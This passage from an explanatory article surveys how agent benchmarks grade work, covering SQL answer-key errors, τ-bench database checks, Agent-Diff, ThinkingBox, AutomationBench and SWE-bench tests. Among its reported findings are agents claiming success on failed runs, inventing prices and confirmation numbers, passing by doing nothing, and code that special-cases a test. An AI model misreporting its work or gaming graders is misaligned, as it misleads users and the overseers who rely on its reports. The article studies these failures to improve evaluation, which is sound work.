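Running a query on a few well-chosen databases reveals many of the ways it differs from the reference query. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (2020) introduced this method for the original Spider benchmark, which preceded Spider 2.0. The databases have the same tables and columns but different rows, and a query passes only if its results match the reference on all of them. In the lap example, the four-row and five-row tables would form a suite of two. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) reports four or more variants for each original database.

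Extra databases help only if the reference is correct. If the reference in the example also sorted the times as text, the fifth row would make the verifier reject an agent that correctly answered "driver 5". Coincidences also seem to have little effect on BIRD's rankings. Jin and Zhu changed the data for 6 of 100 randomly sampled BIRD questions, and the rankings of 16 agents with and without these changes had a correlation of 0.95.

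### Correct queries that fail

Ambiguous questions cause the opposite error. A BIRD question about thrombosis patients asks for the "doctor's diagnosis", but the database has a `Diagnosis` column in both the `Patient` and `Examination` tables. Suppose a patient has "lupus" in the first and "thrombosis" in the second, and the reference query reads the first. An agent that reads the second is marked wrong, even though its interpretation is reasonable and its query works.

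The French Grand Prix question was ambiguous too. It didn't specify the year of the race. It also used the word "who" for the driver with the slowest time, but the reference returned the driver's ID number, so an agent that gave only the name would fail. Under Spider 2.0's rule, an agent could avoid this second problem by returning both the name and the number, but BIRD's rule would reject that table for its extra column.

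Seven Spider 2.0 tasks also had a requirement that was not stated in the question. The reference query removed quotation marks from the results, and the verifier rejected any answer that kept them.

Spider 2.0's grading script can accept several reference tables for one task, which helps with ambiguous questions only if someone has anticipated the alternative answers. According to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), the developers originally released one reference query per task. As more teams submitted results, the developers discovered that many tasks had several valid queries with different correct results, and they have had to keep updating the grading.

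### From writing a query to working in a data warehouse

A BIRD database has 54 columns on average, and a model can receive a description of all of them in its prompt. Spider 2.0's databases average more than 700 columns, and some hold terabytes of data on cloud services such as BigQuery and Snowflake. Its reference queries are, on average, nearly five times as long as BIRD's. In the original version of Spider 2.0, the agent started with a project folder and a connection to the database. It could run queries and scripts, read the results and revise its work. For some tasks, it also needed to consult documentation, such as an explanation of how to calculate a patent's originality score.

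The most elaborate tasks used dbt, a tool that builds new tables from raw data by running a series of SQL files. The annotators took a working project, such as one that processes sales records from Salesforce, and deleted the files that produce one or more of its tables. The instruction might ask for a daily report on key sales activities. The agent has to find the definitions of the missing tables in the project's configuration files, explore the raw data, write the missing SQL and run the project. Instead of grading a query, the verifier compares tables in the finished database with reference tables.

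When Spider 2.0 launched in November 2024, the best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, completed 21% of all tasks and 10 of the 78 dbt tasks. It solved 12% of the tasks that needed external documents, compared with 27% of the other non-dbt tasks. Lei and colleagues found that agents usually had the right strategy for the tasks with documents but failed to translate the documents' requirements into SQL.

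In May 2025, the developers replaced the original setting with a separate set of 68 dbt tasks, according to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* repository. Technology companies mostly compete on Spider 2.0-Snow, which has 547 questions about Snowflake databases and supplies table descriptions and documentation. Agents can still explore the database over many steps, but the verifier grades only the final table.

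### Grading changes to a database

Execution accuracy does not work for instructions that change data. If an agent has to raise the credit limit of every customer in the north by 10%, a correct command may return no table. A verifier can instead query the database afterwards and check that the northern limits have risen by the right amount and the others have not changed.

LiveSQLBench, a newer benchmark from the BIRD team, scores questions by comparing output tables and scores commands that change the database by running test cases.

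*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu et al., 2025) extends LiveSQLBench with a user simulated by a language model. Each of the 600 tasks in the full set has two parts, and the first is deliberately ambiguous. For example, the user may refer to "urgent care", which depends on a score whose definition the annotators have removed from the documentation. The agent has to ask for the missing information. In BIRD, a good agent can fail because a question is ambiguous, but here it can find out which reading is correct.

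The simulated user could undermine the test by giving away the answer, which Huo and colleagues had seen earlier simulators do. Their simulator first sorts the agent's questions into three types: questions about a planned ambiguity, other reasonable questions, and inappropriate requests, such as asking for the solution. It then replies, refusing inappropriate requests.

Once the agent has passed the first part, the user makes a follow-up request. This may depend on what the agent did earlier, such as a table it created. The agent also has a limited budget, and every action costs part of it. In the more open of two settings, the budget is

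B = 6 + 2m + 2λ

where m is the number of planned ambiguities and λ represents the user's patience. With four ambiguities and a patience of 3, the agent has 20 units to spend on exploring the database, asking questions and testing queries. GPT-5 completed 17.0% of the tasks in this setting in October 2025. It completed only 8.7% in the other setting, a more scripted conversation in which it had one chance to correct a failed query.

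### Errors in the reference answers

Jin, Zhu and two colleagues checked the reference answers for 498 questions from BIRD's development set and for the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow tasks with public reference queries. A review agent built on OpenAI's o3 first examined each answer by running its own queries on the database. Two of the researchers independently checked every case it flagged, and all four settled disagreements. The team then looked for similar errors in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also included 161 errors that the company Arcwise had reported earlier.

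They found errors in 263 of the BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider 2.0 tasks (62.8%). *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, a shorter paper by the same team (Jin, Choi and colleagues), gives an error rate of 66.1% for Spider 2.0-Snow, so the team seems to have reclassified a few tasks.

The most common problem in both benchmarks was that the annotators had misunderstood the data. For instance, BIRD's school database contains both schools and school districts, and several reference queries counted the districts as schools. Other errors were in the SQL itself. One Spider 2.0 query swapped latitude and longitude, and four others left out nearly all of the last day in a date range because they treated the end date as midnight at the start of that day.

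To guard against such mistakes, BIRD's developers had two annotators write each query independently, and experts stepped in if the results differed. This catches slips by one person but not misunderstandings that both share. For the school database, both annotators worked from the same description, which labelled the column that separates schools from districts as not useful.

Other audits of BIRD found many errors, although the rates vary. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412 of the 1,534 questions in the development set, or 27%, whereas Jin and Zhu corrected 48 in a random sample of 100 from the same set. The rates probably differ partly because *MCI-SQL* checked whether the question, hint and query agreed, while Jin and Zhu also compared them with outside knowledge. In BIRD's training set, *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026)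 found errors in 61.1% of the questions its experts reviewed, and wrong reference queries in 52.1%. A language model used as a reviewer found only 24.5% of the errors, though it was usually right when it flagged one.

These error rates differ from the share of runs that the verifier graded wrongly. One BIRD question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its hint wrongly equates this with "K-12", which includes kindergarten. Jin and Zhu count this as an error. An agent that follows the hint will still match the reference and pass, but one that correctly excludes kindergarten may fail.

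### What the corrections did to the rankings

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu ran 16 open-source agents on their 100 random questions, before and after correcting the 48 faulty ones. On average, an agent's result changed from fail to pass on 16.4 questions and from pass to fail on 8.0. That is about 24 changed grades per agent, roughly half the number of corrected questions. The researchers rewrote 19 of the questions and the agents answered the new versions, so some of the changes reflect clearer questions as well as better answer keys.

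| Agent | Score before | Score after | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 62% | 81% | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% | 52% | 15 | 16 |

The agents moved by five places on average. Contextual-SQL fell from first place to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The correlation between the rankings on the two versions was 0.32.

With 100 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about five points, so the agents' ranking might change less with a larger sample. However, their ranking on the uncorrected sample correlated at 0.85 with their ranking on the full development set, which suggests that sampling noise isn't the main cause of the changes. CHESS's 19-point gain is also hard to attribute to chance.

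CHESS's gain suggests that BIRD had marked some of its correct queries wrong. Correcting only the reference query turned 12 of its fails into passes. In five of these cases, the annotators had forgotten to exclude duplicates when counting. SFT CodeS-15B, a model trained on text-to-SQL data, had made the same mistake on two of those five questions and lost both passes when the researchers corrected the reference queries. If the errors in BIRD's training set resemble those in its development set, training on BIRD could raise a model's score by teaching it to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

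### Recent scores

When BIRD appeared in 2023, GPT-4 scored 54.9% on its test set with the hints and 34.9% without them. Data engineers and students scored 93.0% with the hints. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports that in 2026 Google announced a score of 80.0% for Gemini-SQL2, which is based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%. Google said Gemini-SQL2 ranked first, but an agent system had already reached 81.7%, so the claim probably refers to BIRD's track for single models. That track restricts the use of agent frameworks, according to Google Cloud's announcement of an earlier result.

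Scores on Spider 2.0-Snow have risen much faster. The best agent at launch scored 23.8%. An entry called Native mini now leads XLANG Lab's leaderboard with 90.3%, followed by a system from AT&T and RelationalAI with 86.3%. The entries are undated, but several leading ones use Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the error rates. If 62.8% of the reference answers were still faulty, an agent that passed every sound task would also have to match about 85% of the faulty answers to score 90.3%. The same calculation for Gemini-SQL2, with BIRD's error rate of 52.8%, gives 62%. Many of the errors may not affect the result, and the reference answers behind these scores may be better than those Jin and Zhu examined. They did not audit BIRD's hidden test set, and they used Spider 2.0's answers as of August 2025, before XLANG Lab updated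 the reference queries and fixed its grading that October.

Scores may also have risen because teams adapted their agents to the answer key. XLANG Lab has published reference answers so that teams can grade their own agents, but teams can also use these answers to adjust an agent until it reproduces the key's mistakes and unstated formatting rules. Running the leading agents on new questions with independently checked answers would show how much of the increase comes from such adjustments.

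## Service and office tasks scored by the records left behind: τ-bench, Agent-Diff and Thinkingbox

When an agent's task is to change a database, the verifier has to inspect the records afterwards, as LiveSQLBench does for single commands. Benchmarks of customer service and office work apply the same method to whole jobs, such as changing a reservation or moving a meeting. The agent may make dozens of tool calls in any order, and its grade depends mainly on the records it leaves. Yao and colleagues' τ-bench, which covers customer service, is one of the most widely used of these benchmarks.

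### One airline task, from policy to verdict

τ-bench covers an online shop and an airline. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read the database, six that change it, and a written policy to follow. A second language model plays the customer.

Take an invented task with a simplified policy. Economy passengers may check one bag for free and pay $50 for each extra one. The agent must describe any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The model playing the customer receives a prompt that the agent never sees:

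> You are Ana Ruiz, user ID ana_ruiz_4821. You want to take two suitcases to Denver, but you have forgotten your reservation number. Ask for the price and pay with your credit card.

Ana asks to add a suitcase. The agent asks for her user ID, looks up her profile and finds the Denver reservation, which has one checked bag. It tells her that a second bag costs $50, and she agrees. The agent then calls a tool that changes the database:

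```
update_reservation_baggages(
  reservation_id = "K4T9QX",
  total_baggages = 2,
  nonfree_baggages = 1,
  payment_id = "credit_card_7302")
```

Ana thanks the agent, and the model playing her produces a marker that ends the conversation. This triggers the verifier. It takes a fresh copy of the original database and replays the reference solution, a sequence of actions written by the task's author. Here the only action that changes anything is the call above, so the expected end state differs from the start in three places:

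| Reservation K4T9QX | Start | Expected end |
|---|---|---|
| Checked bags | 1 | 2 |
| Bags paid for | 0 | 1 |
| Payments | $214 ticket | $214 ticket, $50 bag |

The verifier compares this database with the one the agent left, and the two must be identical. An agent that looks up the flights first still passes, because reading doesn't change the database. One that adds the bag for free fails, and so does one that adds it correctly but also alters Ana's return trip. When the customer needs certain information, the verifier also searches the agent's messages for it, in this case for "50".

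This method requires each task to have only one acceptable end state. If Ana's prompt did not mention a credit card, an agent that charged her gift card would leave a different database and fail. Task writers do not always foresee such alternatives. Cao and colleagues found tasks where the database comparison rejected a legitimate alternative that a plain-language condition accepted.

### When the simulated customer makes a mistake

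Conversations cost little to run when a model plays the customer, but the model can depart from its instructions. If it asked for three suitcases when its instructions gave a different number, an agent that did exactly as asked would fail the task.

In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. Two annotators reviewed each conversation in a set where GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. The customer made at least one error in 47 of 100 airline conversations and 20 of 50 retail ones. Most of these errors were harmless, but in 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail ones, the error made the task impossible for any agent to complete.

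Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, in *Lost in Simulation*, found that agents' success rates on the retail tasks also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A gap of that size between two published scores therefore means little unless both teams used the same model to play the customer.

Errors by the simulated customer can also let an agent pass by accident. Cao and colleagues saw the customer put the end marker in the same message as its confirmation, which stopped the conversation before the agent could act. An agent about to make a forbidden change would then leave the database untouched and pass.

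### τ²-bench: customers who have tools

In τ-bench, only the agent can change anything. In technical support, the company can change settings on its own systems, but the customer often has to do part of the work, such as restarting the phone. Barres and colleagues added a telecom domain to τ²-bench in which the simulated customer has 30 tools for a simulated phone, such as one that turns airplane mode on or off. The agent has 13 tools for the company's systems. It has to tell the customer what to do and work out from the replies what happened.

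A program builds the telecom tasks from small parts. Each part has functions that create a problem, functions that solve it and functions that check whether it is gone. Suppose a traveller's mobile data doesn't work:

| | Airplane mode | Roaming |
|---|---|---|
| Create the problem | Turn airplane mode on | Disable roaming on the customer's line |
| Solve it | The customer turns it off | The agent enables roaming |
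| Check | The phone has a connection | Mobile data works abroad |

The generator combines parts by joining their functions. It then runs the set-up and the solution, and confirms that every check succeeds. It also confirms that the task remains unsolved until the last solution step, so an agent cannot pass by doing nothing. Barres and colleagues sorted the parts into 15 groups of alternatives and took at most one from each group, which gave 2,285 tasks. They selected 114 of these, each with two to nine parts, for the benchmark.

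The telecom verifier runs only the checks and does not compare whole databases. It therefore accepts any successful repair, but it would miss an unrequested change to the customer's phone plan unless a check covered it.

Giving the customer tools made the simulation more reliable, because the model playing the customer no longer has to make up what the phone displays. A tool reports the phone's state instead. Annotators found errors in only 8 of 50 telecom conversations, 3 of them serious enough to prevent success.

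Part of the difficulty of the telecom tasks comes from having to guide another person. In a separate test, the agent received a description of the problem and controlled all the tools itself. When the agent had to work through the customer instead, the success rate fell by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for OpenAI's o4-mini.

### Scores and versions

Scores on the telecom tasks have risen from poor to nearly perfect. In 2025, GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the telecom tasks, 74% of the retail tasks and 56% of the airline tasks. GPT-5 later reached 95.8% in telecom, 81.6% in retail and 62.5% in airline, according to leaderboard figures quoted by Inspect Evals, a library of benchmark implementations. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%. GPT-5.1 led on the airline tasks with 80.0% on November 20, 2026, in runs by OpenRouter, a service offering models from many providers.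 Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a database of test results, marks the benchmark as saturated.

The airline figures are imprecise because they come from only 50 tasks. GPT-5 scored 58.0%, with a standard error of 7.1 points, when Inspect Evals ran it once on each task.

Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 also have known problems in their grading or instructions, according to the page *τ-bench (airline, original)* from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project based at Princeton University. Its companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives results for the other 26. In some of the faulty tasks, the reference solution cancels a flight that the policy forbids the agent to cancel, so an agent that follows the policy fails.

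In March 2026, Sierra, the company that develops these benchmarks, announced an extension called τ³-bench. It has a banking domain, in which the agent must search a collection of documents for the rules and for some of its tools. Banking is much harder than telecom, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 24.7% on it. τ³-bench also has a voice version that simulates callers with accents, background noise and bad connections.

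The 2026 update also fixed many older tasks. *MAD-OPD* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a training method, reports more than 75 airline and retail fixes. Such corrections make old and new scores hard to compare. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) applied new versions of the grader to stored conversations, so that any difference came from the grading alone. Release 1.0.0 had changed the criteria for 14 airline tasks, which reversed the verdict on 77 of 800 conversations and swapped the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Release 1.0.1 corrected the banking grader, which moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Results for the current release, 2.0.0, appear in a separate table from those of earlier versions.

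Regrading can also produce wrong scores. Some telecom files contain runs without a customer, in which the agent controlled the phone directly. For four of these files, the regrading software did not detect this setup and rebuilt the environment without the phone's tools. None of the replayed phone actions had any effect, so scores dropped by 59 to 82 points. The software printed warnings about individual actions but still reported the scores as if they were valid.

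### Passing without doing anything

Suppose another customer asks for a refund on a cheap ticket that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel. The agent should refuse, so the reference solution leaves the database unchanged. Any agent that also leaves it unchanged passes, whether it checks the booking and explains the rule, gives useless replies until the customer gives up and ends the conversation, or falsely tells the customer the refund is on its way.

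Tasks that only require the agent to look something up have the same weakness if the verifier does not also search the agent's messages for the answer. Zhu and colleagues exposed this problem with their checklist for benchmark design and found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. A 40% score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle airline customers.

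If such tasks were removed, the benchmark could no longer test whether an agent refuses improper requests, an important part of customer service. A better remedy is to make a correct refusal leave a record. If the agent had to close a support ticket with the reason "not eligible for refund", an agent that left the database unchanged would fail. A few of the newer benchmarks below do this.

### Correct records after broken rules

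An agent that charges Ana $50 without asking her first leaves the same database as one that gets her consent. The fault is in the conversation, which τ-bench's comparison of databases ignores. Cao and colleagues, who classed 27% to 78% of three models' passes as "corrupt", counted a pass as clean only if it also met six conditions:

- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- It described the policy correctly.
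- It did what it told the customer it had done.
- It reported prices, dates and other data accurately.
- It respected the customer's wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

Each of the six conditions has a value of 0 or 1. The researchers multiplied these values by the original pass-or-fail score, so violating any one condition turns a pass into a fail.

| | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mistral Large 3 |
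|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, original score | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail, clean passes only | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| Airline, original score | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline, clean passes only | 44% | 30% | 9% |

In retail, Mistral's model beat Kimi on the original score but fell behind it once the conditions applied. Mistral's model often made up details such as prices and confirmation numbers. GPT-5 sometimes said it would do something the customer had agreed to, but then didn't make the tool call.

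To check the GPT-5 judge, the researchers reviewed 150 randomly chosen violations and confirmed 134. They also read all 131 corrupt passes from the airline domain and agreed with the judge on about 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. These checks show that most reported violations were real, but they don't measure how many the judge missed, so the true share could be higher.

It is less clear how serious the violations were, because each counts equally, whether the agent made a forbidden change or misdescribed a rule that did not affect the outcome. In the airline cases, forbidden actions made up 24% to 35% of the violations, and the others were mainly false statements about the policy or the data. A company might tolerate some of these false statements, but it would not want an agent that invents confirmation numbers, even if the database ends up right.

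### Conversations the grader skipped

The verifier in τ-bench starts only when a conversation formally ends, either because the customer model produces the end marker or because the agent transfers the customer to a human. In November 2026, Liu showed that this rule had distorted a public leaderboard.

HAL tested nine models on the airline tasks with two harnesses: Tool-Calling, which was written for τ-bench, and the Generalist, which was meant for many benchmarks. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the models scored 13 points lower with the Generalist. This suggested that a general-purpose harness greatly reduces accuracy.

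But the Generalist worked until it considered the job done, sent the customer one closing message and exited. The customer model usually did not reply with the end marker, and without it the verifier did not run and HAL stored the conversation as a failure. In Ana's case, the agent could have added the bag, charged the right amount and still scored zero. The verifier graded 98% of the Tool-Calling conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's.

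Liu replayed the agents' actions from the ungraded conversations in a fresh copy of the database and applied the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, which put it level with Tool-Calling. The effect on individual models varied:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
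| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |

The tie does not prove that the Generalist handled the customers equally well. Most of its gain came from tasks in which an unchanged database is the right result, so those passes have the weakness described above. On tasks that require a change, its score rose only from 28% to 33%. That gain is more convincing because the agent made the required change itself in each of the 23 additional passes. The same lenient rule had always applied to the Tool-Calling conversations, so the regraded comparison is at least fair.

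HAL's team reproduced the error and now marks the Generalist's scores as a lower bound. The published numbers themselves have not changed.

Liu found a related fault in the stored trajectories. When the verifier replays the reference solution, the software adds those actions to the same list as the agent's. Of the 2,334 airline records, 68% include actions from the verifier. In 58 records, the agent never used a tool, yet the list contains the complete reference solution. A researcher who graded these trajectories would credit the agent with actions it didn't take.

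The same rule affected another study. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes an attempt to train a controller that decides when an agent should act and when it should hand over to a person. To compare the two choices, the researchers copied a conversation at a certain point, forced one choice and let the conversation continue for a fixed number of turns. It reports that the controller chose to hand over in all 6,771 test decisions. Conversations cut off at the turn limit never formally ended, so they scored zero whatever the agent had done. This probably made handing over look like the only choice that ever worked.

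Liu recommends that leaderboards show, next to each score, the share of conversations the verifier graded. A reader who saw "30%, half of conversations graded" would not have drawn the conclusion that the original table suggested.

### Grading the difference between two states

A verifier can list what changed between the first and last states and compare that list with the changes the task required, instead of comparing two finished databases. A run can then fail because a change is missing, wrong or unwanted.

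WorkBench (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) was an early benchmark that graded office work by its effects. Its 690 tasks involve five databases, including emails and a calendar. GPT-4 completed 43% of the tasks. Its mistakes included sending an email to the wrong person, which a check that looked only for the right email could miss.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies the method to copies of four workplace services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. The agent writes programs that send requests to what appear to be the real services, and the harness redirects the requests to the copies. Each copy only needs to respond like the original to the kinds of requests the tasks involve, so the researchers could build it from public documentation.

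The harness saves every table before and after the run. If each record has a unique ID, the difference has three parts:

- added: records whose ID exists only afterwards
- deleted: records whose ID existed only before
- updated: records whose ID exists in both but whose contents differ

In one Box task, the agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, one in the history folder and one misfiled in the main folder. It must delete the misfiled copy, read the other, and tag that one "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. The verifier compares the records from before and after the run. Exactly one file with "crisis" in its name must have disappeared from the main folder, and exactly one file with "crisis" in its name must have changed and have the tag at the end.

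These statements allow more variation than a comparison of whole databases, because they don't specify every field. But an agent can pass by adding the tag without reading the file. It can also delete an unrelated holiday photo and still satisfy both statements. The recorded difference includes the deletion, but the run fails only if the verifier also rejects unlisted changes, so the author still has to decide which changes to forbid.

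Agent-Diff has 224 such tasks, and Pysklo and colleagues ran nine models on them. Two language models drafted the tasks, and human reviewers checked that an agent could complete them. An ideal agent would need 1 to 24 requests per task, or 5.3 on average. In two thirds of the tasks, the agent has to find the necessary IDs itself. Each task counts towards the total score in proportion to its number of statements, so the Box task has a weight of two.

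In τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, the whole final database must match the target, so changes to unrelated records are caught. Pysklo and colleagues are wrong to argue that τ-bench misses such changes in these tasks because it checks only the target state. Their criticism fits the telecom tasks in τ²-bench better. If every run starts from the same state, comparing final databases gives the same verdict as comparing complete lists of changes. The practical advantage of a list is that the benchmark's author can be strict about some changes and lenient about others.

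### One task, two verdicts

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes two ways to check a hotel task in ThinkingBox, a framework for testing business agents. In the task, a customer wants a quiet room, away from lifts and ice machines. The agent should add this request to the booking and close the support ticket with the right resolution. One check looks for the expected values in the booking and the ticket. The other compares a hash, a short code calculated from the whole database, with the hash of the expected database. If any record differs, the hashes will almost certainly differ too.

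The two versions agree on a correct run and on one in which the agent only claims to have added the request. They disagree when the agent changes something else as well:

| What the agent did | Expected values | Whole database |
|---|---|---|
| Added the request and closed the ticket | Pass | Pass |
| Told the customer it was done but changed nothing | Fail | Fail |
| Did the job and also cancelled the customer's other booking | Pass | Fail |
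| Did the job and also left a harmless internal note | Pass | Fail |
| Cancelled the other booking, restored it exactly, then did the job | Pass | Pass |

The check of expected values gives a false pass in the third row, and the comparison of whole databases arguably gives a false fail in the fourth. A difference check could handle both cases by allowing notes on the ticket but forbidding any other change to bookings. The cancellation in the last row, like the restored invoice folder, would show up only in the trajectory.

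Both of Microsoft's versions also require the wording "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines", so an agent that added a comma after "room" would fail unless the booking tool standardised the text.

### Where ThinkingBox still needs a model judge

The agent should also tell the customer that the hotel cannot guarantee a quiet room. The database does not record this message, and the agent could phrase it in many ways. Thinkingbox therefore uses a model judge to check whether the response says that the preference is subject to availability. The judge makes only this yes-or-no check, while code checks the booking and the ticket.

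This narrow question is easier to answer than whether the agent served the customer well. But the verdict still depends on a model, because a run passes only if the judge's output is yes. Microsoft does not report how often the judge is wrong.

The accompanying benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench, has 507 tasks from five fictional organisations in retail, car insurance, travel, banking and consulting. Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on every task. GPT-5.4 had the highest average success rate, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 58.5%. The repeated runs separate models that look alike on average:

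| Model | Average success | Passed at least once in 20 | Passed all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

Kimi solved more tasks at least once than Opus did, but Opus repeated its successes more reliably. Even GPT-5.4 passed all 20 attempts on only 128 tasks.

Microsoft assigned each failed run to one main category. On average, 77.5% of failures involved a tool error or an unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. In 12.1%, the agent made a wrong change, and in 2.5% it never attempted the required one. The remaining 7.9% were due to the agent's response.

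Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 14.7% of the insurance runs, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 58.2%. Microsoft does not explain the difference. Opus may be worse at this work, but a harmless habit, such as adding a note to every ticket, can also cause hundreds of failures when the grader compares databases strictly. Someone would have to read a sample of Opus's failed runs to find out.

### AutomationBench: many applications and no partial credit

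The benchmarks so far confine each task to one company's systems or one service. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests work that spans several applications. Shepard and Salimans work for Zapier, a company that connects business software, and modelled the tasks on workflows that its customers had found difficult to automate. The benchmark simulates 47 applications and has 600 public tasks and more than 600 private ones. The private tasks determine the leaderboard scores.

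In one example, a Zoom meeting and a calendar event overlap. The agent has to find the company's priority rules in a spreadsheet, decide which takes precedence and add "[RESCHEDULED]" to the title of the other. It then has to post a Slack message with both IDs. The agent isn't given a list of the functions it needs and has to search about 500 to find them.

The verifier checks only the final state of the applications, and the agent must satisfy every condition to pass. Some conditions require that something did not happen. Without these, an agent that could not work out who should receive an email might pass by sending it to the whole company. Shepard and Salimans also trained models on the tasks to see how the models would exploit the grader, and closed the loopholes this revealed.

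AutomationBench's choice of tasks avoids two of the problems described above. Each task requires at least one change, so an agent cannot pass by doing nothing. If a task calls for judgment, such as how urgent a request is, the agent must record its decision in a field that code can check. This removes the need for a model judge, but the benchmark therefore does not test whether an explanation is clear or a message is polite. When a message must contain certain text, the verifier looks for an exact match, so a sensible paraphrase fails.

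In April 2026, the best models passed fewer than one task in ten:

| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.9% | $1.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.6% | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.6% | $1.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | $0.18 |

Broken tasks can produce scores this low, so Shepard and Salimans tested a version with hints about which functions to call. Even small models such as Haiku then passed about 80% to 100% of the tasks, so the verifier can detect success on most of them. Some hints may still have supplied information that the original instructions should have contained, and the researchers reviewed only a sample of the tasks by hand.

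Opus and Gemini also solved mostly different tasks. Gemini solved only 29% of the tasks that Opus did, and together they solved about 17% of all tasks. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since each score comes from a single run.

Shepard and Salimans deliberately made easy tasks harder by adding irrelevant records, similar names and conflicting rules, so the low scores do not mean that agents can do only a tenth of ordinary office work. On a separate set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, Haiku passed 97%.

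A stronger reason for inspecting the records is that agents usually claimed success when they had failed. They did so in 72% of Opus's failed runs, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's. Often the agent had processed only some of the items on a list but reported that all were done.

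## Code changes scored by a project's own tests: SWE-bench

Benchmarks such as AutomationBench need people to write every task and its success conditions. For programming tasks, much of this material already exists, because open-source projects keep a public history of reported problems, the changes that fixed them and the tests that came with the fixes. SWE-bench turns this history into tasks in which the agent edits a real program and the project's own tests determine whether the agent passes.

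### From a bug report to a verdict

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. The researchers kept accepted requests that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests with and without each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

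One of them comes from SymPy, a library for algebra, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as an example of a good task. SymPy's function `kernS` turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that it crashed on "(2*x)/(x-1)" because it used a variable named `kern` before giving it a value. The pull request that fixed the bug added this line to the tests:

```
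assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
```

The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so it is a fail-to-pass test. Tests that pass both before and after the change are pass-to-pass tests, which check that the agent has not broken anything else. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests.

The agent receives the issue and the old code but not the tests. When it stops, the verifier applies its changes to the old code and runs both groups of tests, all of which must pass. Here is how four possible changes would fare:

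| The agent's change | Fail-to-pass | Pass-to-pass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects how the function uses `kern` | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Catches the crash and returns nothing | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Stops the crash but breaks other expressions | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Treats "(2*x)/(x-1)" as a special case | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The last row is a false pass, because similar expressions would still crash.

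The verifier uses the project's version of the test files, so an agent's edits to them don't count. An agent that sensibly renamed a function in both the code and the tests could therefore fail. To prevent this, the research group Epoch AI tells agents not to modify the tests (*SWE-bench Verified*).

### Cheap tasks with borrowed tests

This method takes little new human work because a user has already written the instruction, a developer has already written the reference solution and the tests, and software does most of the selection. The same process can collect issues newer than a model's training data, which would avoid contamination, but AI companies mostly reported scores on fixed sets of tasks.

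The drawback is that the tests can reject correct solutions, because developers wrote each test to check a particular change they already knew. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue describes a function that ignores its `copy` setting. The test requires the function to give a warning with the exact wording that the developers settled on while discussing the pull request. An agent sees neither the discussion nor the test, so it has almost no chance of passing.

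The first scores were very low. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues, but it was given a selection of files and had to write its change in one attempt instead of working as an agent. By August 2024, the best agents resolved 20%. It was unclear how many of the remaining failures were due to errors by the agents.

### SWE-bench Verified

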